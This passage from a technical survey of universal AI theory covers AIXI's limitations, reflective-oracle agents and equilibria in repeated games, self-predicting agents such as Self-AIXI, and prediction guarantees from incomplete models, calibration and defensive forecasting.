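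Dogmatic priors do the same damage when the odds are computable and the true environment is among the hypotheses. AIXI therefore has no guarantee about untried actions even in computable environments, so an incomputable one does not remove it. A better prior would not fully solve the problem. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, cite a 2011 theorem of Lattimore and Hutter about policies that never randomise, which include AIXI. For any such policy and any $\varepsilon$ below one quarter of the maximum reward, there is an environment in which the policy's value does not eventually stay within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible.

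### Conditioning on actions or predicting them

When AIXI makes forecasts, it treats its actions as inputs from outside the world. Wyeth and Hutter mention a common comparison with someone playing a video game, who presses buttons and watches the screen without supposing that the game is simulating the player.

AIXI treats its own actions as inputs, so it doesn't have to predict them, even though they are incomputable. But if the environment contains a second AIXI agent, that agent's incomputable actions can be among the percepts the first has to predict. Meulemans and colleagues point out that such environments are outside the class of environments AIXI considers, so there is no guarantee that the agents' forecasts of each other will converge.

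An agent that is part of the world should perhaps predict its own actions by the same laws as everything else. This changes what it learns from them. For example, suppose an agent gives equal weight to two hypotheses about itself, a button and a lamp. In the first, the agent presses the button with probability 0.9 and the lamp is on. In the second, the agent presses it with probability 0.1 and the lamp is off. The button does not affect the lamp under either hypothesis.

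If the agent conditions on its actions, as AIXI does, pressing the button gives it no evidence about the lamp, and it still gives the lamp a 50% chance of being on. If it predicts its actions, pressing the button is evidence for the first hypothesis and raises the chance to 90%. If the lamp being on brings a reward, the agent that predicts its actions will press the button, although it is certain that the button does nothing.

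Philosophers call this method evidential decision theory. It judges an action by what the action would be evidence of, whereas causal decision theory considers only what the action would cause.

The difference disappears if the agent's policy and its environment are independent in the prior. Wyeth and Hutter consider a mixture that pairs every policy with every environment and multiplies their weights. The agent's actions then give it information only about its own policy, and its percept forecasts match AIXI's up to the usual constant factor.

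### Joint AIXI

The most direct way to put AIXI's actions into its data is to let the universal predictor $M$ forecast actions and percepts as one sequence. Wyeth and Hutter call the resulting agent joint AIXI. It plans like AIXI, but takes the probability of the next percept from $M$, given all actions and percepts up to that point.

They study it in a very simple environment with two actions, 0 and 1, where the only percept is a reward equal to the action. The history is then a doubled sequence, so the theorems about selected bits apply directly. For some sequence of actions, $M$'s total log loss on the percepts is infinite.

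AIXI's usual mixture does not have this problem. If the copying environment takes 20 bits to describe, the mixture loses at most about 20 bits on the percepts, whatever the actions are. Joint AIXI's forecasts therefore do not dominate AIXI's. Wyeth and Hutter conjecture that AIXI's forecasts do not dominate joint AIXI's either, because actions sometimes carry useful evidence about percepts, as in the lamp example.

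They also briefly describe a third mixture, which dominates the other two. It uses only each joint hypothesis's forecasts of percepts given actions, and weights the hypotheses by how well those forecasts have done. A hypothesis gains no weight by predicting what the agent does. Some members of the mixture treat actions as evidence, and others treat them as inputs.

Rescaling $M$ at every step, which gives the normalised predictor $M_{\text{norm}}$, makes joint AIXI more reliable. The probability of the correct percept then tends to one in every deterministic lower semicomputable environment, for every infinite sequence of actions, as long as the environment keeps producing percepts. A program can compute each percept from the history by approximating the percept probabilities from below until one exceeds one half. The percepts therefore follow a computable rule, even though the actions between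 them can be arbitrary.

This guarantee is still weaker than AIXI's. When the actions in the copying environment follow Andreev and Kumok's sequence, $M_{\text{norm}}$'s total log loss on the percepts is infinite, so even the rescaled forecasts do not dominate AIXI's. For environments that involve chance, convergence under arbitrary actions is an open problem, and Wyeth and Hutter doubt that it holds.

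All these failures depend on a worst-case choice of actions, but joint AIXI chooses its own actions and, as Wyeth and Hutter stress, may never choose a damaging sequence. In the copying environment, the best policy is to choose 1 forever, and $M$ would learn that history almost at once. If the environment is computable and the agent's actions follow a computable policy, the whole history follows a computable distribution, so Solomonoff's theorem applies to it. But joint AIXI's policy need not be computable, and nobody has shown whether it learns to act well in reasonable environments.

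### A planner among its own hypotheses

Reflective oracles let planners, as well as predictors, be among their own hypotheses. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor used one to define reflective AIXI, which plans with a mixture of all environments that a machine with the oracle can produce. The planner can belong to this class only if it can use the oracle to choose its best action.

The difficulty is again an exact tie between two actions, which a machine with the oracle can never confirm. Leike and colleagues avoid having to confirm it. For actions $\alpha$ and $\beta$ with values $V(\alpha)$ and $V(\beta)$ between 0 and 1, they build a machine that outputs 1 with probability

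$$\tfrac12\big(1+V(\alpha)-V(\beta)\big)$$

and ask the oracle whether this is more than one half. If the values are 0.62 and 0.60, the probability is 0.51, the oracle says yes and the agent takes $\alpha$. If the values are equal, the question falls on the boundary and the oracle may answer at random, which does no harm because both actions are equally good. With more than two actions, the agent compares them in pairs.

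The best policy for any environment in the class is therefore also computable with the oracle. The planner's hypotheses now cover its own actions, as well as environments that contain other such planners. Wyeth and Hutter add that the planner is limit-computable if the oracle is, whereas AIXI in general is not. They see this as a reason to approximate reflective AIXI instead of AIXI.

### Matching pennies and the grain of truth

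In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. The first wins if the sides match, and otherwise the second wins. Suppose they play forever, and each predicts the other with a mixture of strategies and makes the best reply. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that in repeated games like this one, such players eventually play almost as in a Nash equilibrium, provided that each gives positive weight to the other's actual strategy, a condition they called a grain of truth.

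It is hard to ensure that each player's mixture includes the strategy the other player actually uses. If each mixture covers all computable strategies, the best reply to it is in general not computable, so the opponent's mixture omits that reply. Meulemans and colleagues explain that adding the missing reply to the opponent's mixture changes the opponent's forecasts and therefore the opponent's own best reply, which may now be missing from the first player's mixture. Adding that reply leads to the same problem again.

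Some small classes of strategies contain the best reply to any weighting of their own members. One example, in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, is the class of strategies that cooperate until some fixed round, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. But Leike and colleagues note that if the class also includes tit for tat, which repeats the opponent's last move, the best reply may be outside the class.

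John Nachbar proved in 1997 and 2005 that for games such as matching pennies, no class of strategies can have four properties at once. Wyeth and colleagues state them as follows:

- The players learn to predict each other.
- The class stays the same under simple changes to strategies, such as renaming the actions.
- For each randomised strategy in the class, there is a deterministic one that only ever takes actions to which the randomised strategy gives more than some fixed probability.
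- Each player always has a nearly best reply in the class.

The strategies that are computable with a reflective oracle lack the third property. Suppose all the machines are listed, and one strategy uses the oracle in round $t$ to find which side machine $t$ is more likely to show, then shows the other. If machine $t$ is deterministic, this strategy gives machine $t$'s choice in that round probability zero. Every deterministic strategy in the class is on the list, so each one has a round in which it takes an action that this strategy gives probability zero.

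Dean Foster and Peyton Young raised a different objection in 2001. They added a tiny random number to each payoff in matching pennies. With probability one, rational players are then never exactly indifferent between heads and tails, so they do not randomise. But an opponent who has learned to predict a player's deterministic moves wins every time. The players therefore either fail to learn or fail to act on what they have learned.

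Wyeth and colleagues give two replies. First, their class of games is countable, so it cannot include every real-valued payoff. Random numbers from a continuous distribution are incomputable with probability one, so the theorem does not cover the games that Foster and Young had in mind. Second, the oracle fills in the forecasts of machines that never produce an output. These forecasts are part of each player's mixture, so the way the oracle fills them in can make players exactly indifferent, which explains how players with computable payoffs can end up randomising.

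### Known games

For known games, Wyeth and colleagues construct a strategy that dominates every strategy computable with the oracle and is itself computable with the oracle. Each player uses it to predict the others and makes the best reply to those predictions. In any computable repeated game, for every $\varepsilon>0$, with probability one the players from some time on behave almost as in an equilibrium where nobody could gain more than $\varepsilon$ by changing strategy. "Almost" means that, with high probability, the probabilities of what happens next are close to those in the equilibrium.

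The players must see one another's moves and know their own payoffs, but they don't have to know anyone else's payoffs or that the others are also Bayesian. In matching pennies, players who care little about future rounds eventually choose heads and tails unpredictably and about equally often. A Bayesian never needs to randomise to make a best reply; the randomness here comes from the oracle's answers at exact ties.

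Untested beliefs matter less in this setting. Kalai and Lehrer showed that if every player's beliefs fit what actually happens, some true Nash equilibrium produces exactly the same play, even though a player may be wrong about how an opponent would respond to a move that nobody makes.

### Unknown games

This reassurance fails when the players also have to learn the payoffs. Leike and colleagues describe two reflective Bayesian agents that play matching pennies without knowing the game, or even that there is another player. The first repeats heads, heads, tails, and the second always shows heads, so the first wins two thirds of the rounds.

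Each player could win every round by responding to the other's pattern. But under some dogmatic priors, each expects disaster if it ever departs from its own routine, so both keep to their routines forever. Their forecasts of what happens to them converge, and both priors contain a grain of truth, yet play never approaches an equilibrium.

To correct such beliefs, an agent has to test them. Thompson sampling, a method that William Thompson proposed in 1933, does this by acting on hypotheses drawn at random:

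1. Draw one environment from the current posterior weights.
2. Follow the best policy for that environment until only a small fraction $\varepsilon_t$ of the weight on future rewards remains.
3. Update the weights and draw again, letting $\varepsilon_t$ shrink towards zero over time.

If each step counts for 1% less than the one before and $\varepsilon_t$ is 0.01, the agent follows each draw for 459 steps. Following a policy for that long matters because some actions bring reward only after many more steps. In the lever example, the harmless hypotheses keep 1% of the weight for as long as the agent pulls only the left lever. Thompson sampling therefore takes about 100 draws on average to select one of them, and the agent then pulls the right lever.

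Wyeth and colleagues use these agents to prove that in any computable game, including a single endless game that never repeats, the probability that a player's strategy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best reply tends to one for every $\varepsilon>0$. The strategies are limit-computable, given a suitable oracle, and the players need no hypotheses that refer to other players.

The weights must sum to one, and a machine with the oracle must be able to compute them. Solomonoff's weights sum to less than one, so drawing a hypothesis from them would sometimes return nothing.

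The theorem's guarantee is also limited in a dangerous world, because it compares the agent's prospects with the best available from its present situation, not from the start. If the right lever ends all rewards, an agent that has pulled it counts as optimal from then on, because nothing it could do would be better. Thompson sampling gains its guarantee by taking risks that a dogmatic agent avoids, and in some worlds it would be better to avoid them.

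The players also don't learn what would happen in situations that never arise. If they knew one another's strategies from the start, they could play an equilibrium in which each player's strategy is optimal even after moves nobody makes. Leike and colleagues prove that such an equilibrium is computable with the oracle, but players who have to learn from experience cannot expect to reach it.

### Predicting oneself instead of planning

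Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, replaces AIXI's search through possible plans with a forecast of its own behaviour. It has one mixture $\xi$ over environments and another, $\zeta$, over policies that it might be following. It then chooses

$$a_t\in\arg\max_a Q_{\xi}^{\zeta}(h,a),$$

where $h$ is the history and $Q_{\xi}^{\zeta}(h,a)$ is the reward it expects if it takes action $a$ now and afterwards behaves as $\zeta$ predicts.

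Choosing the best next action improves on the predicted policy by one step. These choices become part of the history, so $\zeta$ can learn to predict them, and the next choice then improves on a better policy. Meulemans and colleagues explain the intuition with an agent that plans $k$ steps ahead. Once its self-model can predict $k$-step planning, planning another $k$ steps on top of it amounts to planning $2k$ steps ahead, and so on.

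Catt and colleagues concluded that Self-AIXI converges to AIXI, but their proof assumed that Self-AIXI's policy was among the policies in $\zeta$, and they did not construct a class for which this holds. Wyeth and colleagues construct one using a reflective oracle. Both mixtures range over machines that use the oracle, and Self-AIXI's policy is then one of those machines. Catt and colleagues' proof also assumed that the agent would behave reasonably in situations it never meets, which nobody had shown for any particular class.

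Kim and Lee remove this second assumption by making the agent explore. They developed their method for another agent, AIQI, which has no model of the environment. AIQI predicts the total reward that will follow each available action, given its own future behaviour, and takes the action with the highest prediction. With a small probability, it picks an action at random instead.

Exploration makes the agent's forecasts eventually accurate for every action, including those it seldom takes. If there are two actions and the agent explores 2% of the time, it takes each with a probability of at least 1%. Its error about the less favoured action is then at most 100 times its overall error, so it tends to zero as the overall error does. For any $\varepsilon>0$, Kim and Lee show how to set up AIQI so that, with probability one, its value eventually stays within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. A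 similar proof works for Self-AIXI with exploration. Both results require a grain of truth, which a reflective oracle can supply. In both, the best possible value is the best achievable from the agent's present situation, so the agent can meet this standard even after a fatal experiment.

### Agents whose actions are evidence about others

Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world. Meulemans and colleagues combine the two in their embedded Bayesian agents, which use a single mixture over universes, each specifying both the agent's policy and its environment. When such an agent acts, it therefore updates its beliefs about the environment as well as about itself, as in the lamp example.

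This matters most when the environment contains similar agents. Suppose a policy takes 20 bits to describe. If two agents share it, describing both takes about 20 bits, rather than the 40 needed to describe each separately. A prior that favours short descriptions therefore gives a universe with two copies about a million times as much weight as it would if their policies were described separately. The bound on the agent's total log loss in that universe falls from 40 bits to 20. Both figures are upper bounds, and Meulemans and colleagues warn that the actual losses may not differ.

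Their main example is a repeated prisoner's dilemma between two copies of one agent. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. The agents care only about the current round and do not know that they are copies. Each initially assigns probability $\alpha$ to the other being a copy and, in the remaining cases, treats the other's policy as an independent draw from its prior over policies.

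The copies always act alike, because they have the same beliefs and break ties the same way. Let $m_k$ be the prior probability that a randomly drawn policy would defect in each of the first $k$ rounds against an opponent that does the same. After $k$ rounds of mutual defection, the probability that the other player is a copy has risen to

$$c=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,m_k}.$$

Let $q$ be the chance that an unrelated player would cooperate next. If the agent cooperates, it expects $2\big(c+(1-c)q\big)$, since a copy would cooperate too. If it defects, it expects $1+2(1-c)q$. Cooperation is better exactly when $c$ is above one half.

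Suppose $\alpha$ is 1% and $m_k$ roughly halves each round towards a floor of 0.001. After six rounds, $c$ is about 0.38. After seven it is about 0.53, so both agents cooperate in every round from the eighth on. If $\alpha$ were 0.05%, $c$ would never exceed one third and they would always defect. Meulemans and colleagues argue for a large $\alpha$ because universes with identical agents have shorter descriptions.

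A causal planner would defect in every round, because it treats the other player's move as fixed, and defecting then always raises its payoff by 1. Meulemans and colleagues give two reasons for using evidential reasoning instead: it makes cooperation possible, and it suits current AI models, which estimate conditional probabilities and do not easily predict the effects of interventions. The first reason will not persuade a causal decision theorist, who denies that cooperating is rational here.

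### Equilibrium relative to one's own beliefs

In a repeated game with known payoffs, embedded agents converge to what Meulemans and colleagues call a subjective embedded equilibrium. In this equilibrium, each agent's policy is best according to its own mixture, and each mixture gives nearly the right probabilities for what happens. The theorem requires a grain of truth about the whole universe, including the agent itself. It also requires the mixture to give every history and action positive probability, since otherwise the agent could not work out what an unusual action would be evidence of. Either a reflective oracle or the reflective universal inductor that Meulemans and colleagues introduce can provide a suitable class of universes.

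The grain of truth condition, that the prior must include the true universe, is more delicate here than in ordinary prediction. A weather forecaster can change priors without changing the weather, but an embedded agent's policy depends on its prior and is also part of the universe. Changing the prior therefore changes what the prior has to include.

If the agents' beliefs about themselves and others are independent, the result reduces to Kalai and Lehrer's, and play approaches a Nash equilibrium. If those beliefs are linked, play need not approach one. For example, mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is a subjective embedded equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium of the single round. Mutual defection is also possible, depending on the prior.

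An embedded agent, like AIXI, doesn't test its beliefs about actions it never takes. Suppose the agent initially assigns a 60% probability to its opponent being a copy of itself, but the opponent actually cooperates whatever happens. The agent cooperates in the first round, sees the opponent do the same, and becomes more confident that they are copies. It could get a payoff of 3 in every round by defecting, but it expects that the opponent would then defect too, so it keeps cooperating and gets 2. Its forecasts of what actually happens become almost perfect, so nothing it sees corrects the mistake.

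Meulemans and colleagues define a stricter version of the equilibrium that can be judged by something other than the agents' own beliefs. In this version, everyone agrees on how the players' policies may depend on one another and uses this to evaluate deviations. Embedded agents reach it only under further conditions. When they also have to learn the game and each sees only part of what happens, they converge to a weaker, correlated form of the subjective equilibrium, because their different experiences act like private but related signals. Each agent's policy is then best given its own history and beliefs.

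## What does a predictor that can model itself guarantee on arbitrary sequences?

The guarantees for planners and games need a grain of truth, meaning that the agent's hypotheses must include the world as a whole. Some guarantees about prediction need much less. Kusum (2026) proved two of these for the reflective predictor $\xi$, a universal mixture over machines with a reflective oracle. First, $\xi$ can learn a computable rule for part of a sequence even if no hypothesis in its class describes the rest. Second, on every sequence, its probabilities come to agree with the observed frequencies, provided the test of agreement is not too sharp.

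Both follow from $\xi$ being in its own class. Any hypothesis that a program can compute from $\xi$'s forecasts is also in the class, so dominance limits how far it can outperform $\xi$ on any sequence.

### A rival that uses the predictor's own forecasts

In the doubled sequences, the first bit of each pair can be anything and the second is a copy of it. A predictor's total loss on the copies equals its regret against a competitor that makes the same forecasts for the first bits but gives each copy probability one.

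This rival is not among the hypotheses of the ordinary universal predictor $M$, but the corresponding rival is in $\xi$'s class. A program with access to $\xi$'s forecasts can apply the copying rule at every second step and leave the other forecasts unchanged. The same works for any rule $f$ that always halts with a forecast of 0, a forecast of 1 or no forecast. If a sequence $\alpha$ obeys the rule, dominance gives, for every $n$,

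$$\sum_{\substack{t\le n\\ t\ \text{selected}}}-\log_2\xi(\alpha_t\mid\alpha_{<t})\ \le\ K(f)+C.$$

The selected steps are those at which the rule makes a forecast, and the constant $C$ covers the instructions for combining the rule with $\xi$'s forecasts.

For a 20-bit rule, ignoring $C$, the total loss on the selected bits is at most 20 bits, and the errors add up to at most about 14. The same bounds hold for a 20-bit law that fixes every bit of the sequence.

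For the normalised predictor $M_{\text{norm}}$, the sum of the errors on the selected bits can be infinite, although Lattimore and colleagues had hoped for a bound of this kind.

As with $M_{\text{norm}}$, the rule needs to halt only on the prefixes of the actual sequence. If it runs forever on some other string, the oracle fills in the rival's forecast there, but this does not affect the rival's loss on the actual sequence.

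The bound does not limit $\xi$'s loss on the free bits. Suppose a world uses a halting oracle to compute $\xi$'s forecasts, sets each free bit to the value to which $\xi$ gives the lower probability, and then repeats that bit. $\xi$ loses at least one bit on every free bit, but no more than about 20 bits on all the copies together.

### Abstaining is different from guessing

The blog post *a simple explanation of incomplete models* gives an example that shows why the rival should not just forecast one half whenever its rule does not apply. A magician flips a coin repeatedly while some friends try to predict the results. Suppose that Joe correctly gives the odd-numbered flips a 60% chance of heads, and that Carl knows that the even-numbered flips always land heads. We turn each friend's advice into a complete hypothesis by adding 50% forecasts for the other flips.

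Joe's hypothesis saves about 0.03 bits per odd flip compared with guessing, while Carl's saves one bit per even flip. After 100 flips of each kind, Joe's hypothesis is about 97 bits behind, so a mixture of the two gives it almost no weight. The mixture then forecasts 50% for the odd flips, although Joe's advice about them was right all along. Joe's hypothesis loses weight because its 50% forecasts for the even flips count as definite claims, and they do worse than Carl's forecasts.

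Sleeping experts avoid this problem by copying the mixture's forecast when they have none of their own. Joe's hypothesis would then lose no weight on the even flips, and the mixture could learn from both friends.

Chiang and Wyeth had already used the idea to prove a bound for $\xi$. In their setup, a schedule determines which expert predicts at each time, and every expert can use the whole history. On any sequence, $\xi$'s total loss exceeds the experts' combined loss on their own stretches by at most the total description length of the schedule and the experts, plus a constant. With three 30-bit experts and a 20-bit schedule, the excess is at most 110 bits, ignoring the constant.

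### Incomplete models

A rule for copies leaves the free bits open, but a hypothesis can also be incomplete in other ways. *Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) represents a partial hypothesis as the set of all probability measures compatible with it. The set must be convex, which means that any weighted average of two compatible measures is also compatible. For example, under the hypothesis that every second bit is a copy, one measure might make all the free bits 0 and another might make them fair coin flips. Choosing between these measures by a coin toss still gives a sequence in which every second bit is a copy.

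In two of Kosoy's examples, an incomplete model does more than specify when to make a forecast. If each observation is a number from 0 to 3, the model might specify only that the next number is odd. If each observation is 0, 1 or 2, it might specify that each value always has a probability of at least 0.1. The second model covers any process observed through a sensor that reports a random value instead of the true one 30% of the time.

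Kosoy places incomplete models between convergence theorems, which often unrealistically assume that the world is simpler than the observer, and regret bounds, which usually cover only short-term forecasts. With an incomplete model, we assume that the source has some simple features and let an adversary choose everything else, even in response to the forecasts.

In the main theorem, Kosoy takes a countable list of incomplete models and, under mild technical conditions, constructs a forecaster that learns every model on the list that the source satisfies, even if there are several. For each of these models, the distance between the forecaster's forecasts of the future and the set of forecasts that the model allows goes to zero with probability one.

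The proof treats the forecasts as prices in a betting market. For each model, it defines gamblers whose bets are profitable if the model is true and the prices violate it. A fixed-point theorem, closely related to the one behind reflective oracles, guarantees prices at which the gamblers as a group make no net profit, so each gambler's winnings are bounded. The forecasts therefore cannot keep violating a true model, because some gambler would then win without limit.

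Kosoy's forecasts cover the entire future, but the distance measure gives less weight to later events. The user has to decide in advance how far ahead the forecasts should be reliable. The theorem gives no rate of convergence, and the forecaster works only for the models on its list.

### Bounds on the probability of the next bit

Kusum considers a narrower type of incomplete model and obtains a rate, using $\xi$ instead of a forecaster designed for a particular list. A probability distribution over one bit is determined by the chance of a 1, so a model can restrict the distribution after a history $x$ by giving computable lower and upper bounds, $l(x)$ and $u(x)$, on that chance. Where the model leaves the next bit open, the bounds are 0 and 1.

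The traffic service's forecasts of a jam affect how many people drive. We might not know how drivers respond, or whether their response follows any computable rule, but we may still know that the chance of a jam is always between 40% and 90%.

Let $d_t$ be the distance from $\xi$'s forecast at step $t$ to the interval that the model allows, so that $d_t=0$ if the forecast is inside it. For every source $\mu$ that respects the bounds, Kusum proves that

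$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbf{E}_\mu\big[d_t^2\big]\ \le\ \frac{\ln 2}{2}\,\big(K(l,u)+C\big).$$

Here $K(l,u)$ is the length of the shortest program that computes both bounds. The proof again compares $\xi$ with another predictor, formed by changing $\xi$'s forecasts.

1. **Move each forecast into the interval.** If $\xi$'s forecast is outside the interval, the rival uses the nearest endpoint. If it is inside, the rival uses it unchanged. A program can compute the rival from $\xi$'s forecasts and the two bounds, so the rival is in the class. On every sequence, $\xi$'s regret against it is at most $K(l,u)+C$ bits.
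2. **Find the expected gain.** The true probability is inside the interval, so a move to the nearest endpoint is always a move towards the truth. The rival's expected advantage in log loss is at least the relative entropy of its forecast from $\xi$'s. Suppose the interval runs from 0.6 to 0.8 and $\xi$ forecasts 0.5, so that the rival forecasts 0.6. With natural logarithms, the expected gain is 0.061 if the true chance is 0.7, and 0.0201 in the worst case, when the true chance is 0.6.
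3. **Convert the gain into a distance.** By Pinsker's inequality, this relative entropy is at least $2d_t^2$. In the example, $d_t$ is 0.1, so the bound is 0.02, just below the worst case.
4. **Add up the steps.** The expected gains add up to the expected regret, which is at most $(K(l,u)+C)\ln 2$. Dividing by two gives the theorem.

Solomonoff's proof uses the source both as the rival in the logarithm and as the measure for taking averages. Here the adjusted forecasts are the rival, so we need the source only for the averages. The source can therefore be outside the class, and even incomputable, and it can respond to $\xi$'s forecasts in any way that respects the bounds.

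Each forecast that misses the interval by more than $\varepsilon$ adds more than $\varepsilon^2$ to the sum. The expected number of such misses is therefore at most

$$\frac{(K(l,u)+C)\ln 2}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

If $K(l,u)+C$ is 50 bits, the expected number of misses by more than 0.1 is at most about 1,730 over an infinite future. In the traffic example, every such miss would be a forecast below 30%.

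The forecasts approach the interval but need not approach the true probability within it. If the chance of a jam were always 45%, a forecast of 85% would satisfy this model. The forecasts of $\xi$ would still approach 45%, because its class contains the complete hypothesis of a constant 45% chance. If no hypothesis in the class describes how the chance varies within the interval, the theorem allows forecasts that are inside the interval but wrong.

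Kusum extends the result to events over the next $m$ bits, such as whether at least one of the next ten bits is a 1. The bound on the total expected squared distance becomes

$$\frac{\ln 2}{2}\,m\,\big(K+\lceil\log_2 m\rceil+C\big),$$

where $K$ now also covers the description of $m$ and the events. For $m=10$ and $K+C=50$, this is about 187, compared with about 17 for a single bit. The factor of $m$ appears because forecasts made at successive steps cover overlapping stretches of the sequence. The proof divides the steps into $m$ groups in which the stretches do not overlap, and uses a separate rival for each group.

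### Rules with exceptions

A rule that gives the exact probability of some bits is an incomplete model whose interval shrinks to a single point at those steps. The theorem then implies that $\xi$'s forecasts on those bits converge with probability one to the rule's probabilities.

This covers a person who labels images and makes a random mistake 1% of the time. Suppose a computable rule gives the correct label for each image, and each label is wrong with probability 0.01, whatever has happened so far. The images can come from any source. If a label takes one bit, $\xi$'s probability for the correct label tends to 0.99. If the rule and the error probability together take 50 bits to describe, the total expected squared error on the labels is at most about 17.

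The exact error rate need not be computable, or even constant. If we know only that each label is correct with probability at least 0.95, the interval for the correct label runs from 0.95 to 1. $\xi$'s probability for that label then eventually stays above any given level below 0.95.

In a deterministic rule, each interval contains only 0 or only 1. To apply the theorem to a single sequence, we can use a source that produces that sequence with probability one. This gives another proof that $\xi$ learns deterministic rules, although the direct bound on log loss is stronger.

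The question of probabilistic rules is still open for $M_{\text{norm}}$. Kusum's proof does not carry over, because $M$'s hypotheses cannot in general copy the predictor's forecasts on the free bits.

### What the constants depend on

The figure of 50 bits is an illustration. For a computable rule, $K$ is an ordinary description length that does not involve the oracle. But $C$ depends on the chosen predictor, and therefore on the oracle and universal machine behind it. The theorem does not limit how large $C$ can be. Because $C$ is the same for every rule and source, the bounds are more reliable for comparing rules under one predictor than for estimating how soon it will learn a particular rule.

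We can measure a rival's complexity by describing it as a program that modifies $\xi$'s forecasts, which is natural in these proofs, or as a machine that uses the reflective oracle directly. The first description can always be turned into the second with a fixed increase in complexity, but Kusum does not know whether the reverse holds for $\xi$.

Dominance alone does not settle this question. Kusum shows that two measures can agree to within a factor of two on every string even when no program can compute one from the other. The difference can lie in tiny details of the forecasts that barely affect the loss.

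Kusum therefore constructs another predictor, $\widehat\xi$, whose forecasts contain enough information to recover every hypothesis in the class. It differs from $\xi$ only after histories that consist of some number of 1s followed by a single 0. Each of these histories stores one forecast $p$ of one hypothesis, by setting the chance of a 1 to

$$\frac13+\frac p3.$$

For example, a stored forecast of 0.7 appears as about 0.567. A program can recover the stored forecast by multiplying this number by three and subtracting one.

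Any sequence passes through at most one of these histories, because it has only one first 0. The change therefore lowers the probability of a string by a factor of at most three, which adds at most 1.6 bits to the total loss. For $\widehat\xi$, the two descriptions of a rival have the same length up to a constant.

### Calibration on every sequence

Kusum's calibration result requires no assumptions about the source, unlike the interval theorem, which assumes that the source respects some bounds. A predictor is calibrated if about 70% of the bits to which it gives a 70% chance of being 1 are 1s, and likewise for other probabilities. Philip Dawid showed in 1982 that a Bayesian predictor is calibrated with probability one if the data come from its own mixture, but his result doesn't cover other data.

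Let $p_t$ be $\xi$'s forecast that bit $\alpha_t$ is a 1. To study forecasts near 70%, choose a function $w$ that gives those forecasts a weight near 1 and distant forecasts a weight of 0. A program must be able to compute $w(p)$ to any precision from approximations to $p$. Let $W_n$ be the total weight over the first $n$ steps. On every sequence for which $W_n$ grows without limit,

$$\frac{1}{W_n}\sum_{t\le n}w(p_t)\,(\alpha_t-p_t)\ \to\ 0.$$

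If $w$ is 1 everywhere, this means that the difference between the average forecast and the frequency of 1s goes to zero. That is a weak property, because forecasts that are too high at some steps can cancel forecasts that are too low at others. A weight that picks out a narrow range of forecasts prevents errors in different ranges from cancelling.

For calibration, we can use a weight that is positive only for forecasts between 0.65 and 0.75 and falls gradually to zero near the ends. If $\xi$ keeps making forecasts in this range, the weighted frequency of 1s eventually stays as close to the range as we like.

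The proof uses a rival that shifts $\xi$'s forecasts slightly in one direction. For a small rational number $y$, it multiplies the probability of each possible next bit $b$ by

$$1+y\,w(p_t)\,(b-p_t).$$

The two new probabilities still sum to one. A program can compute them from $\xi$'s forecasts, so the rival is in the class and its advantage over $\xi$ is bounded on every sequence.

Suppose $\xi$ keeps forecasting a 70% chance of a 1, but 75% of the bits are 1s. With $y=0.1$ and a weight of 1, the rival forecasts 72.1% and gains about 0.006 bits per step on average. If the regret bound is 50 bits, $\xi$ can keep making this error for at most about 8,600 steps. A negative $y$ similarly limits forecasts that are too high.

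The proof also gives a rate. For any positive $y$ up to one half, the weighted average error after $n$ steps is at most

$$\frac{A}{y\,W_n}+y,$$

where $A$ is the regret bound multiplied by $\ln 2$. With a regret bound of 50 bits, a total weight of one million and $y=1/128$, the average error is at most about 0.012.

Calibration alone does not make forecasts useful. On the sequence 010101..., a predictor that always forecasts one half is perfectly calibrated but never learns the pattern. Dominance rules out this failure for $\xi$, since one short hypothesis predicts the whole sequence.

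### Why the weights must vary continuously

Kusum's result and Dawid's use different tests, so they don't necessarily contradict each other, though they seem to. Dawid's point is that every forecasting system is badly calibrated on some sequence. His example is a sequence that goes against each forecast, with a 0 after any forecast of exactly one half.

*Defensive Forecasting* (Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, 2005) traces the difference to a jump in Dawid's test at exactly one half. The test puts forecasts below one half in one group and the rest in another. Every bit is a 1 in the first group and a 0 in the second, so the predictor fails badly. A continuous weight cannot separate forecasts just below one half from those just above it.

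The jump also breaks Kusum's proof. The rival would have to apply a weight that is 0 when $\xi$'s forecast is at most one half and 1 when it is higher. If the forecast is exactly one half, no approximation of it is precise enough to show which weight applies. A program can compute a function from approximations of its input only if the function is continuous.

Continuous tests are still demanding. Let the weight be 0 for forecasts up to one half and then rise linearly to 1 at 0.51. On the contrarian sequence, every forecast with positive weight is above one half and precedes a 0, so its error is at least one half. If the total weight grew without limit, the weighted average error would have to go to zero, which is impossible here, so the total weight must stay finite. $\xi$'s forecasts must therefore approach one half so quickly that the sum of their distances above it is finite. The same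 argument works for forecasts below one half.

A forecaster can pass tests with sharp boundaries by randomising, and Vovk and colleagues note that very little randomness is enough. The world must produce the next bit without access to the outcome of the random choice, or it could contradict the final forecast too.

### Defensive forecasting

Calibration on every sequence does not require a reflective oracle. Vovk and colleagues obtain it with an ordinary program by treating forecasting as a game against a gambler. Before each forecast, the gambler announces a continuous function $S(p)$, the amount to bet on a 1 if the forecast is $p$. After the bit $b$ appears, the gambler's capital changes by

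$$S(p)\,(b-p).$$

The forecaster can always prevent the gambler from making money:

- If $S(p)$ is zero for some $p$, forecast that $p$. The gambler then bets nothing.
- If $S(p)$ is positive for every $p$, forecast 1. The gambler can then only break even or lose.
- If $S(p)$ is negative for every $p$, forecast 0, for the same reason.

One of these cases must apply, because a continuous function cannot change sign without passing through zero. To get calibrated forecasts, we apply this method to a gambler who would become rich if the forecasts were not calibrated.

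*Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (2007) traces the continuous method back to Levin. Perdomo and Recht (2025), in *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting*, give simple versions in which a finite list of continuous functions defines the tests. A binary search finds each forecast, and after $T$ steps the average error on the tests is at most a constant divided by $\sqrt T$. They stress that the method corrects past errors and assumes nothing about the future.

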